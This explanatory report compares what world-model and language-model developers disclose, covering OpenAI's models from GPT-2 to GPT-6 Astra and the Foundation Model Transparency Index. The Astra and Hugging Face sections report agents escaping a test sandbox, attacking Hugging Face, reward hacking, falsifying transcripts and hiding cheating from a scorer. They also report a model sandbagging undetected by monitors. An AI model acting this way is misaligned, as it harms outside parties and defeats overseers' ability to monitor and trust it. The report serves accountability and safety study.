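# What world-model and language-model companies disclose about their data, architecture and business

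## What AI developers can disclose, and what a world model is

A company that develops an AI model knows things about it that nobody can find out by using it, such as what data it learned from, how many chips the training took and which tests it failed. Disclosure is the part of this knowledge that the company shares with others. Companies usually share it in technical reports, which are their own papers on how they built a model and how it performs, and in model cards or system cards, which describe a model's intended use, limits, evaluations and safeguards.

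Public debate about disclosure has mostly concerned large language models (LLMs), such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Investors and researchers are now moving into another family of AI systems, called world models. *National Security and Policy Implications of World Models* (Tran, 2026), a primer from the US think tank Institute for Security and Technology, puts the investment in the billions of dollars. Whether world-model developers disclose more or less than LLM developers depends on what each kind of model is made from and what counts as disclosure.

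### The next word and the next moment

A large language model learns, mainly from text, to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given the words "The robot pushed the cup and the cup", it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. "Fell" or "slid" gets a high probability, and "sang" gets a very low one. The model then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

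A world model predicts how an environment will change, often in response to an action. In the same case it starts from what the robot's camera sees, a cup on a table, together with a command to the arm: ten centimetres to the left. Its prediction is what the camera will see next, perhaps the cup nearer the edge with its handle turned. As conditional probabilities, the two tasks look like this:

- language model: P(next token | tokens so far)
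- world model: P(next observation | observations so far, action)

The action is the important addition. If the command changes to a gentler push, the prediction should change too. *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, treats it as a central goal of the field that a model should predict the results even of actions that never occurred in its training data.

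Martial Hebert, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, told the Associated Press in *‘Godmother of AI’ and tech entrepreneurs draw investors by pivoting from chatbots* (2026) that picking up a cup involves the geometry of the scene, the movement of the hand and the contact between hand and cup. He called this "much more complex than just predicting the next word in a sentence". The distinction between world models and language models is not perfectly sharp, because many language models now also take in images, sound and video. In *From language models to world models*, an article from the innovation lab of the French data protection authority, Chatellier (2026) acknowledges that such models have learned some physical regularities but still reason about them inconsistently.

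### Three kinds of world model

The name "world model" covers very different systems. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), World Labs co-founder Fei-Fei Li complained that it is used both for a video model that produces gorgeous but impossible flames and for a physics engine that simulates combustion faithfully. She sorts the systems by function into renderers, which produce images for human eyes, simulators, which produce geometry and physics, and planners, which choose actions. But one product can fit more than one category. Li's essay presents World Labs' own model, Marble, as a first move into simulators, while the Stanford brief she co-wrote classifies it as a renderer. A model's output is easier to agree on, and sorting by output gives three kinds.

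An **interactive video model** generates the next video frames in response to a user's or agent's actions. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's Genie 3. The user supplies a starting scene and then a stream of actions, such as turning left. The model generates each frame in real time and uses it as part of the input for the next. In a conventional video game, engineers write the code for gravity, collisions and light. An interactive video model has no such code, so any physics it has is in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A pushed cup is a patch of pixels that moves roughly as cups moved in the training videos. These models need very large amounts of video. Narrower ones also need a label for each action in the footage, whereas Genie 3, according to Tran, works out the actions from unlabelled video.

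A **3D scene generator** outputs an explorable three-dimensional scene. Marble takes text, images, video or a rough spatial sketch, and World Labs describes two outputs. One consists of Gaussian splats, clouds of small soft-edged blobs of colour that a computer can draw from any viewpoint. The other is a collision mesh, a surface that a physics engine can use to calculate contact. Chatellier described such scenes in March 2026 as static. To find out what happens to the cup, one would hand the mesh to a physics engine, and that works only if the mesh treats the cup as an object separate from the table. The data problem is also different from that of video models: 3D material with explicit geometry and physical annotations is, by World Labs' estimate, orders of magnitude scarcer than internet video. (The company, based in San Francisco, announced in September 2026 that it was joining the chipmaker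 AMD, according to World Labs' *Research & Insights* page.)

A **JEPA**, or joint embedding predictive architecture, predicts a compressed representation of what comes next, rather than pixels or words. During training, V-JEPA, the video version that Yann LeCun's group developed at Meta, hides blocks of a video across several frames. It then predicts a vector, a list of numbers, that represents what happened in the hidden part. The colour of a falling ball does not help with that prediction, so the model learns to discard the colour and keep the motion. For the cup, the output would be a vector for "cup after the push", which a human reader cannot interpret until someone connects it to a task such as steering a robot arm.

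V-JEPA 2, which Meta and the Montreal institute Mila published in June 2025, learned from more than one million hours of internet video, according to Chatellier. Tran reports that 62 hours of robot data were then enough for it to plan movements with unfamiliar objects. Quanta Magazine (2025) explained that adapting V-JEPA to a task, the second stage of training, takes some human-labelled data, though much less than training a whole system for that task from scratch. Tran also cites early benchmarks in which JEPA matched generative world models with roughly 1.5 to 6 times less training data, but adds that nobody yet knows whether the advantage holds at scale. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs in Paris, which continues this approach.

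Sources disagree about which systems count as world models. Chatellier excludes ordinary video generators such as OpenAI's Sora, because a finished clip cannot respond to a different action. Li counts these generators as renderers. LeCun's test, given in an interview quoted by the Associated Press, is whether the model lets an AI agent "predict the consequences of its own actions".

### What there is to disclose

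The same four headings can cover language models and all three kinds of world model if the units can differ. For example, one developer reports the amount of training data in tokens, and another reports it in hours of video.

| Heading | Item | What the developer has to give for the item to count as published |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources | A list, by name, of the datasets or collections that make up the training set |
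| | Amount | A figure in tokens, images, hours of video, 3D scenes or hours of robot operation |
| | Licences | The licence or other legal basis for each source |
| | Filtering | The rules for removing or keeping material |
| Architecture and compute | Parameters | The total number of weights |
| | Design | A description from which a specialist could build the same kind of network |
| | Hardware | The type and number of chips used in training |
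| | Training compute | The number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) |
| Commercial details | Prices | A price list |
| | Revenue | Revenue booked in a stated period |
| | Customers | Their names, or the number who pay |
| | Product plans | A named product with an expected date |
| Safety | Evaluations | Results together with the test method |
| | Safeguards | The measures in force and what they are meant to stop |
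| | Incidents | A dated account of failures and misuse, or a statement that there were none |

Training data is where the two families differ most. The material behind a language model is largely text that anyone with a web crawler can collect. Video is plentiful too, and Fortune (2026) describes world models as training on millions of hours of it. But Zhang and colleagues argue that the scarcest input for world models is action-labelled interaction data: robot trajectories, records of people steering robots from a distance, and sensor streams from vehicle fleets paired with the control signals. A company has to run machines in the real world to get these. (Li heads World Labs, which the brief discloses in a footnote, and she has a commercial interest in how policymakers see the field.)

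Naming the websites used to train a language model shows rivals where to find the data. Rivals can copy much less if they learn that a world model was trained on 10,000 hours of a particular robot's operation, because they would still need the robots. So a world-model developer may have a strong commercial reason to keep such data private but a rather weak one for refusing to describe it.

The same safety documents can be more informative for some kinds of model than for others. Evaluators of a language model ask whether an answer is accurate, unbiased and safe. For world models, Zhang and colleagues add further questions, such as whether objects stay put as the viewpoint moves and whether scenes change in physically plausible ways. A JEPA is even harder to evaluate because it outputs vectors. Tran points out that model cards and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave)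 were developed for systems whose output people can read, and a flaw in a vector may become apparent only when a robot acts on it. Readers can therefore learn little from an evaluation of a JEPA unless the developer also names the task to which it attached the model.

### Published, partly published or withheld

Each item gets one of three grades.

- **Published**: the developer has given everything in the right-hand column of the table, for a named model, in a document that anyone can read without a contract or special approval.
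- **Partly published**: the developer has given something specific that an outsider could in principle check, but not all of it. Examples are two datasets out of an unstated number, or a test score without the method. A revenue run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, also belongs here, because it is not the same as revenue booked.
- **Withheld**: the developer has given nothing specific. Adjectives do not count, so a sentence about large and diverse video data leaves both sources and amount withheld.

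If all the items under a heading have the same grade, the heading gets that grade. Otherwise, it counts as partly published. For example, a developer that discloses the number of parameters and the design but not the chips or FLOP has partly published its architecture and compute.

Only the developer's own statements count as disclosure. Leaks, newspaper figures from unnamed sources and outsiders' reconstructions do not, so Tran's description of how Genie 3 learned is not a disclosure by Google. Details of an older model do not carry over to its successor, and details from a former employer do not carry over to a new company, so Meta's papers on V-JEPA are not disclosures by AMI Labs. An item that does not exist, such as the price of a product not yet on sale, is not counted. If a developer says nothing about incidents, that item counts as withheld, because a reader cannot tell whether there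 were no incidents or the developer did not report them.

### Who gets to know

These grades measure disclosure to the public. A developer can withhold an item from the public and still give it to regulators, auditors or customers. Regulators can demand documents where the law allows, and they often have to keep trade secrets confidential. Auditors, meaning outside parties who test a model or check a developer's records, usually work under an agreement that limits what they may publish, so the public may see their conclusion without the evidence. Customers receive documentation and prices under contract.

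For world models, even a customer may need more than documents. Zhang and colleagues describe a public agency that wants to buy a self-driving shuttle. The agency needs to test rare and dangerous situations, which in practice requires simulation. The most useful simulator is often the vendor's own because it draws on proprietary details of the vehicle's sensors and known failures. Without access to it or to an independently validated alternative, the agency relies on the vendor to build the system and to vouch for it. In Stanford HAI's *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), Amy Zegart, a co-author of the brief, proposed that every government purchase require independent testing, access to the simulation and real-world validation.

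The people who appear in training footage can't use these private channels, because they are neither regulators nor customers. World models learn from recordings of streets, homes and workplaces, and Chatellier (2026) notes in *Data-hungry World Models* that the sources of such data are not always clearly defined. Apart from any rights under data protection law, the people recorded have only the public documents to rely on.

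### Open weights, open data and a published paper

People often call a model "open" without saying which part of it is open. With open weights, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model, adapt it and test it. The download also reveals two items in the table: the number of parameters and, with the code needed to run the model, its design. It reveals nothing listed under training data, so a researcher could test an open-weight world model extensively and still not know whose videos it was trained on.

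Open data lets outsiders inspect the training set for private recordings, copyrighted work, or test questions that the model saw in advance. With enough chips and the training recipe, they could also try to repeat the training, but the data alone doesn't give them a working model. A published paper only describes the work. It may list every dataset without releasing any, or explain a new method in detail but leave out the data, and readers have to trust its results until someone reproduces them.

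The three come in every combination, and the label "open source" does not show which are included. A columnist in Mint's *Bots in the real world* called HY-World 2.0, a world model from the Chinese company Tencent, open source, but the label left unclear whether the training data was included. Zhang and colleagues are more exact, naming three separate things that industry and universities have already released: world-model weights, training recipes and evaluation tools.

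### The claim under test

According to a common account, the developers of early language models released them openly, while the newer companies that build world models are secretive. This account suggests that the kind of model explains the difference. An early language-model developer that withheld its weights or data would be evidence against the claim about early openness, and a world-model company that publishes papers, code or weights would be evidence against the claim about secrecy.

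The suggestion about the cause is harder to test, because the account compares old language models with new world models. If disclosure fell across the whole industry as the money grew, world-model companies would look secretive beside the language-model developers of 2019 but not beside those of 2026. Separating the two explanations requires comparing language-model developers in 2019 with those in 2026, and comparing language-model and world-model developers in the same year.

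## OpenAI from GPT-2 to GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has documented each of its main language models since 2019. Because these documents all come from one developer, they are useful for checking whether early language models were open and what changed afterwards.

### GPT-2 and the staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 without releasing the full model. In the announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it disclosed that the model had learned from 40 GB of internet text. It held the trained model back because of concerns about malicious uses, and released a much smaller version. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, listed the uses that worried the company: fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. The larger versions followed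 over nine months:

- February 2019: 124 million parameters
- May: 355 million, with a dataset of text generated by all four sizes, to help others build detectors
- August: 774 million
- November: the full 1.5 billion, with code and weights

Solaiman and colleagues describe the staged release as a plan from the start, but MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI first withheld the full model and only moved to a "staged release" in May.

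OpenAI used the delay to find out whether its fears were justified. It gave four research institutions access to the larger models and published a generic version of the legal agreement it had used. Its staff also watched online forums, where they found people with little technical skill discussing misuse but no clear case of it. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could still change its plans for the largest one. Meanwhile, students at two universities had replicated GPT-2, and one group had published a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that "security through obscurity" was no longer a valid strategy, because motivated people could reproduce the results.

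OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2 and released the model's weights, but it never released the full training set, WebText, which consisted of pages that Reddit users had linked to. Four years later, *MixCE* (2023), a paper on training methods, still described the full dataset as unavailable.

### GPT-3 and its table of sources

OpenAI published a more detailed paper for GPT-3 but did not release the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that the model has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It also names five data sources. Filtered text from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, had 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the training mix. WebText2, an enlarged version of WebText, had 19 billion tokens and made up 22%, and a book collection called Books1 had 12 billion and made up 8%. The rest came from a second book collection, Books2,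 and English-language Wikipedia.

Readers can check figures this exact. If 60% of the 300 billion training tokens came from Common Crawl, the model was trained on 180 billion tokens from that collection, or 0.44 of it, which matches the paper. For WebText2, the same calculation gives about 3.5 passes through the collection, but the figure in the paper is 2.9. Readers can also estimate the training compute, which is about 3 × 10²³ FLOP at the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token.

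GPT-2 and GPT-3 were each only partly open. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell which books were in Books1 and Books2, two of GPT-3's training datasets, and *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) noted that neither had been released. A researcher in 2020 knew a good deal about how GPT-3 was made but could use it only through OpenAI's own service, whereas anyone with suitable hardware could run GPT-2.

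### What OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) covers the making of the model in a few sentences. GPT-4 is a transformer, the network design that most language models share. It learned from publicly available data, "such as internet data", and from data that OpenAI licensed from third parties. OpenAI then adjusted it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of the answers steer further training. The company declined to give further details about:

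- the architecture, including the size of the model
- the hardware
- the training compute
- the construction of the dataset
- the training method, "or similar"

OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding these details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which detail. It also set no date or condition for publishing them. It promised to share more with third parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

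Most of the report describes what GPT-4 can do, but OpenAI withholds details there too. OpenAI showed that it had predicted GPT-4's final training error from models trained with up to 10,000 times less compute. The graph sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so it shows relative compute but not the actual amount. OpenAI discloses only in footnotes to the test results that parts of BIG-bench, a collection of test tasks, got into the training set by accident, and that it deliberately included some of the training problems from GSM-8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

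Outsiders have learned a little more from the tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, which OpenAI does publish. Developers build a tokenizer by repeatedly merging the most frequent pairs of characters in a sample of text, so the merges reflect what was in the sample. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) used this to estimate that code made up 62.6% of the data behind the GPT-3.5 tokenizer, which OpenAI reused for GPT-4. It estimated that 39% of the data behind the tokenizer for GPT-4o, a later model, was non-English text. The method seems sound on a known case, because it estimates that GPT-2's data was 99.1% English, and OpenAI had filtered that data to be English-only. These estimates are only clues to what the models were trained on, since a tokenizer's sample may differ from the model's training data.

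### Is secrecy safer?

The argument from misuse is simplest for weights, because once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot recall it or stop them from removing its safeguards. In 2019 a contributor to The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended OpenAI, arguing that AI research is sustainable only if researchers consider how people might misuse released models. Holding weights back also requires good security. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

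However, a spammer can't do anything with a parameter count or a list of websites, so withholding those needs a different argument. If OpenAI publishes its recipe, rivals can build comparable systems sooner, perhaps with weaker safeguards, and everyone has less time for testing. This would justify exactly the omissions in the GPT-4 report. The argument assumes that rivals can't work out the recipe themselves. The student replications of GPT-2 cast doubt on that assumption for small models, but it's more plausible for a model that only a few companies can afford to train.

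Critics have two main replies. First, outsiders can't verify a company's claims about a model if they don't know how it was made. For example, OpenAI reported that it had checked GPT-4's training data for exam questions, but readers can't check the result themselves. Second, commercial motives can pass for safety motives, because a company interested only in its market share would withhold the same details, though OpenAI did openly cite competition as a reason.

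A fairer test of motive is whether a company lets qualified outsiders see what it keeps from the public, since an auditor who doesn't build models poses neither risk. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended audits during staged releases and suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. If the company chose, auditors might worry about losing access if they published unflattering results.

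OpenAI's open-weight models offer another way to separate the motives. In August 2025 it released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model card gives their sizes (about 117 and 21 billion parameters), their design and the chip-hours used in training. It also describes a test in which OpenAI fine-tuned the larger model for harmful biological and cyber tasks, to see what a malicious user could make it do. The card describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens" of text with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge, and mentions filtering for hazardous material. OpenAI released neither the dataset nor a list of sources.

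OpenAI may have kept its list of sources private because of competition or fear of copyright claims. The risk of misuse does not explain the decision, because OpenAI had by then accepted that risk in publishing the weights, and the list would have added little to it.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship, on 3 September 2026. The launch page, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, consists mostly of test results and customer quotations. It lists developer prices of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Neither its main text nor the safety overview gives a parameter count or a figure for training compute. According to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI stated that it trained Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. Without the chip type and training duration, nobody can calculate the training FLOP from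 that number.

The data and training section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence about where the data came from. It mentions "diverse datasets" and a filtering pipeline that, among other things, reduces personal information. The rest of the section says in general terms that the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is more informative. The EU's AI Act requires such a public summary, and OpenAI's follows a form with fixed questions.

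| Question | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Amount of data | More than 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl; the others appear only as types |
| Licences bought from rightsholders | Neither "yes" nor "no" but "other", with a note about broad partnerships |
| Main domains crawled | Kinds of site, such as patent repositories and legal resources, with no domain names |
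| Data from users | Interactions with products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings |
| AI-generated data | Output of GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and of unnamed internal and third-party models |

All the amounts are in the highest band on the form, which has no upper limit, so the text data could be 11 trillion tokens or 100 trillion. The model outputs text, but the band for its video data starts at a million hours, roughly what Meta's world model V-JEPA 2 learned from. OpenAI adds, however, that transcripts, captions or metadata stand in for part of the footage.

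OpenAI is much more forthcoming about safety. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is the company's first model to reach the Critical level of cyber capability under its own risk framework. With the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. The overview also reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it.

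The favourable results need more careful reading. On the launch page, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of runs of a difficult or impossible hacking task, compared with 0% for Astra. Six days later, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how this test related to Astra's training. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. On 22 September, it also corrected some health results because it had misconfigured the test. These revisions are easy to find in the public change log.

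### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI built that hacking test after an accident in July 2026. Several of its models, running as agents that could use tools on their own, were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. They broke out of their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged its role in a post on 21 July and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August.

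Unlike a system card, an incident report has to explain events that the developer did not plan, including its own mistakes. OpenAI disclosed a series of missed chances:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and gaining internet access that it was not supposed to have.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
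- On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of an internal software server. OpenAI took the server offline, fixed several weaknesses and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.
- On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence of its own agents' involvement only on 20 July.

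Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these failures. The report also explains how training had encouraged the behaviour, in more detail than the Astra card's training section. In one case, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the setup, copied the original and received a reward for it, which made similar behaviour more likely. Impossible tasks made the problem worse. No model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and these 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

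In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave the agents. She also found the report less technical than the one Hugging Face published on 29 July, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

At OpenAI's invitation, two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research also spent six days at the company. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board and about 700 joined the attack.

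METR and OpenAI also give different accounts of the motive. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find or steal solutions. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to generate the answers. Their logged reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check. The motive matters for prevention because better protection of answer keys would not stop an agent that already has the answers and wants to hide how it got them.

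The two reports are also hard to reconcile on tampering. OpenAI wrote that it had observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none had affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found small-scale falsification in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The reports may be describing different records, but the public has no way to check.

METR's independence was limited. OpenAI set the period under investigation, excluded its own response from the scope, and could redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to publish only thirty excerpts of raw reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. It acknowledged that its drafting and editing were influenced by the worry that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators again, though it stood by its conclusions. The 2021 proposal for a neutral board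 was meant to remove this worry. Even so, METR's report corrected the account of a central point, which OpenAI's report alone could not have done.

### Less about data, more about safety?

OpenAI seems to have disclosed less over time about its data and architecture, and more about its safety tests and incidents. The decline in architecture disclosure applies to the models that OpenAI sells access to. It published GPT-3's size and design but withheld GPT-4's, and its main launch documents for Astra do not give them either. OpenAI did disclose the architecture of its gpt-oss models, though anyone who downloads the weights can count the parameters anyway.

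Disclosure about data, by contrast, fell sharply between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and has since recovered somewhat. The EU summary for Astra is less precise than GPT-3's table but far more informative than the GPT-4 report. The recovery seems to be due to EU law rather than a greater willingness to disclose, because the system card, whose contents OpenAI chooses, still has only one sentence on where the data came from.

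Safety disclosure has grown since the GPT-2 papers, which already covered misuse, bias and the detection of generated text. Some of the growth reflects the models' greater capabilities, since GPT-2 could not break into servers. The incident reports also had an outside trigger, as Hugging Face had made the attack public before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. This case therefore can't show whether OpenAI would report a serious failure that nobody else had noticed. METR has since asked companies to log such incidents systematically and open the worst ones to independent researchers, The Decoder reported.

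Disclosing more about safety does not make up for disclosing less about data. To judge Astra's 0% on the hacking test, for example, an outsider would need to know how closely its training resembled the test.

All four headings for GPT-6 Astra are graded as partly published, but the items under them differ a great deal. Incidents are only partly published because the dated account covers GPT-5.6 Sol and unreleased models, one of them from Astra's family. The table omits revenue because the other commercial items already have different grades.

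| Heading | Published | Partly published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | None | Sources, amount, licences, filtering | None |
| Architecture and compute | None | Hardware (number of chips but not type) | Parameters, design, training compute |
| Commercial details | Prices | Customers (a few names), product plans (wider access "in the coming weeks") | None |
| Safety | Evaluations (many on private test sets), safeguards | Incidents | None |

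## What language-model companies disclose, as measured by the Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) compares how much companies disclose about their foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other US universities have used it to score each company out of 100 for what it makes public about its flagship model. The third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies, all but one of them for a model that produces text.

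### How the researchers score a company

The index has 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question worth one point:

- 34 on inputs, such as training data, chips, energy and cost
- 30 on the model, including its architecture, capabilities, risks and release
- 36 on use, for example who uses the model and how the company monitors it after release

The index's researchers contacted 23 companies in April 2025 and asked each to write a report answering all 100 questions. Seven agreed: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer. For another six (Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI), the researchers wrote the reports themselves from company websites, code repositories, model cards, papers and regulatory filings. An AI agent searched the same material and, for an average of 13 questions per company, found information the researchers had missed. The researchers checked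 its findings and decided all the scores. The remaining companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, did not take part, and one company said its team was too busy.

Two researchers scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the other cases by discussion. All 13 companies then saw their draft scores and had a week to make an initial response. Scores rose by an average of 9.7 points after companies clarified or added to their answers, with AI21 Labs gaining 19 points.

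### What earns a point

A company has to give a number to earn the point for data size, and five of the 13 companies earned it in 2025. In the first two editions, one significant figure was enough, such as 4 trillion tokens or 200 thousand images, according to the copy of the criteria in Hugging Face's *Responsible AI resources*. OpenAI's open-ended figure for GPT-6 Astra's text data would probably fail under that rule.

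The index gives no points for general statements about where data came from. OpenAI wrote that it had trained o3, its flagship model for the 2025 index, on public information from the internet, information from third-party partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, published by Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, gives this answer a zero for data acquisition methods. The answer leaves out, for instance, whether other models generated any of the data.

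The scoring can be strict even with a company that discloses a lot. In the 2024 edition, IBM described how it filtered copyrighted material out of its training data. Stanford CRFM's *IBM*, the scored report on the company's Granite models, nevertheless gives it zero on copyright status. Describing a filter does not disclose the copyright status of the works that remain.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers architecture in an indicator called "basic model properties", along with input type, output type, size and components. Anyone who uses a company's product can see the input and output types, but revealing only those doesn't earn the point. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned neither this point nor any of the other three for information about the model. An answer that this report would count as "partly published" can therefore score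 zero in the index.

Under one generous rule, a company can earn a point by stating that it lacks the information and naming the party that has it, such as a cloud provider that knows how much energy the training used. This probably explains how Writer scored 100% on usage data, although no company published detailed figures on how much people used its model. Writer and IBM, which sell to other businesses, told the researchers that they lacked usage information from the companies deploying their models.

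### The 2025 scores

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025.

| Company | Model | Open weights | Who wrote the report | Score | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Yes | Company | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | No | Company | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Yes | Company | 66 | Fell by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | No | Researchers | 46 | −5 |
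| Google | Gemini 2.5 | No | Company | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | No | Company | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | o3 | No | Company | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Yes | Researchers | 32 | New |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Yes | Company | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Yes | Researchers | 26 | New |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | No | Researchers | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | No | Researchers | 14 | New |
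| xAI | Grok 3 | No | Researchers | 14 | New |

IBM's 95 is the highest score in the index's history. It earned all 34 points on inputs, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

Companies scored lowest on the properties of their training data, meaning its size, languages and subject areas, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it. They earned 15% of the available points there, and eight of the 13 earned none. The next lowest scores were 25% for usage data, 26% for training compute and 29% for the model's impact. Wan and colleagues also point out that, by outside estimates, the developers whose models took the most compute disclose the least about it.

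Companies scored better on disclosing their evaluations, but outsiders can do little to check many of the results. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of their model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM published the code and prompts that others need to repeat those tests. None of the 13 disclosed how much the training data overlapped with the test questions.

The total score can hide differences between companies on individual topics. Anthropic scored 14 points more than DeepSeek overall, but it earned no points for compute, where DeepSeek came third. Anthropic earned more than half the points for monitoring after release, and DeepSeek earned none.

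### Open weights without open data

The five companies with open-weight models scored higher on average than the other eight. But their scores vary so much that the average doesn't describe any of them well. IBM and AI21 Labs average about 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba average about 30. These two groups differ in their points on inputs and basic model information.

| Topic (points available) | IBM | AI21 Labs | DeepSeek | Meta | Alibaba |
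|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the company acquired data (12) | 12 | 11 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Properties of the data (5) | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Compute (9) | 9 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model information (4) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

All five are open about the model itself, much of which outsiders can learn from the weights anyway. Design details also spread easily after a release. Nvidia, for example, documents that Qwen3.5, a later Alibaba model, includes 512 specialised sub-networks and a router that picks ten of them for each token. Outsiders cannot learn what the training data was from the weights in the same way.

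DeepSeek earned its four points on compute by disclosing the length of its final training run, the chips it used, who provided them and how it divided computing power among its teams. DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned one point on data properties, for disclosing roughly how much text went into DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3. Neither company disclosed which text it used.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, has gone further with its OLMo language models. In 2024, it released the first OLMo's weights, training code and training text. Wan and colleagues cite the text, called Dolma, as an open corpus of three trillion tokens. Outsiders can therefore inspect what OLMo learned from, which they can't do for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen 3. The index covers only companies, so its table of scores leaves out Ai2, one of the most open developers of language models.

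### How much did disclosure fall?

The index team announced the 2025 results in Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The fall from 58 to 40.69 is a poor measure of the decline in transparency.

The overall average fell to 41 partly because the set of companies changed. The average for the nine companies that appeared in both years fell by only about 5 or 6 points, to 49. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, and the five companies that left the index had averaged about 63 in 2024, so both changes lowered the overall average.

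Only nine of the index's 100 indicators were unchanged, 55 were new, and the team adapted the rest from older ones. It also deliberately made several indicators harder to meet. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, even one as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development.

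Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2023 the researchers relied on what companies had already published. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, all 14 companies submitted reports, disclosing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, and the average score rose. In 2025 only seven of 13 companies submitted reports, and the average score fell. Those seven averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25.

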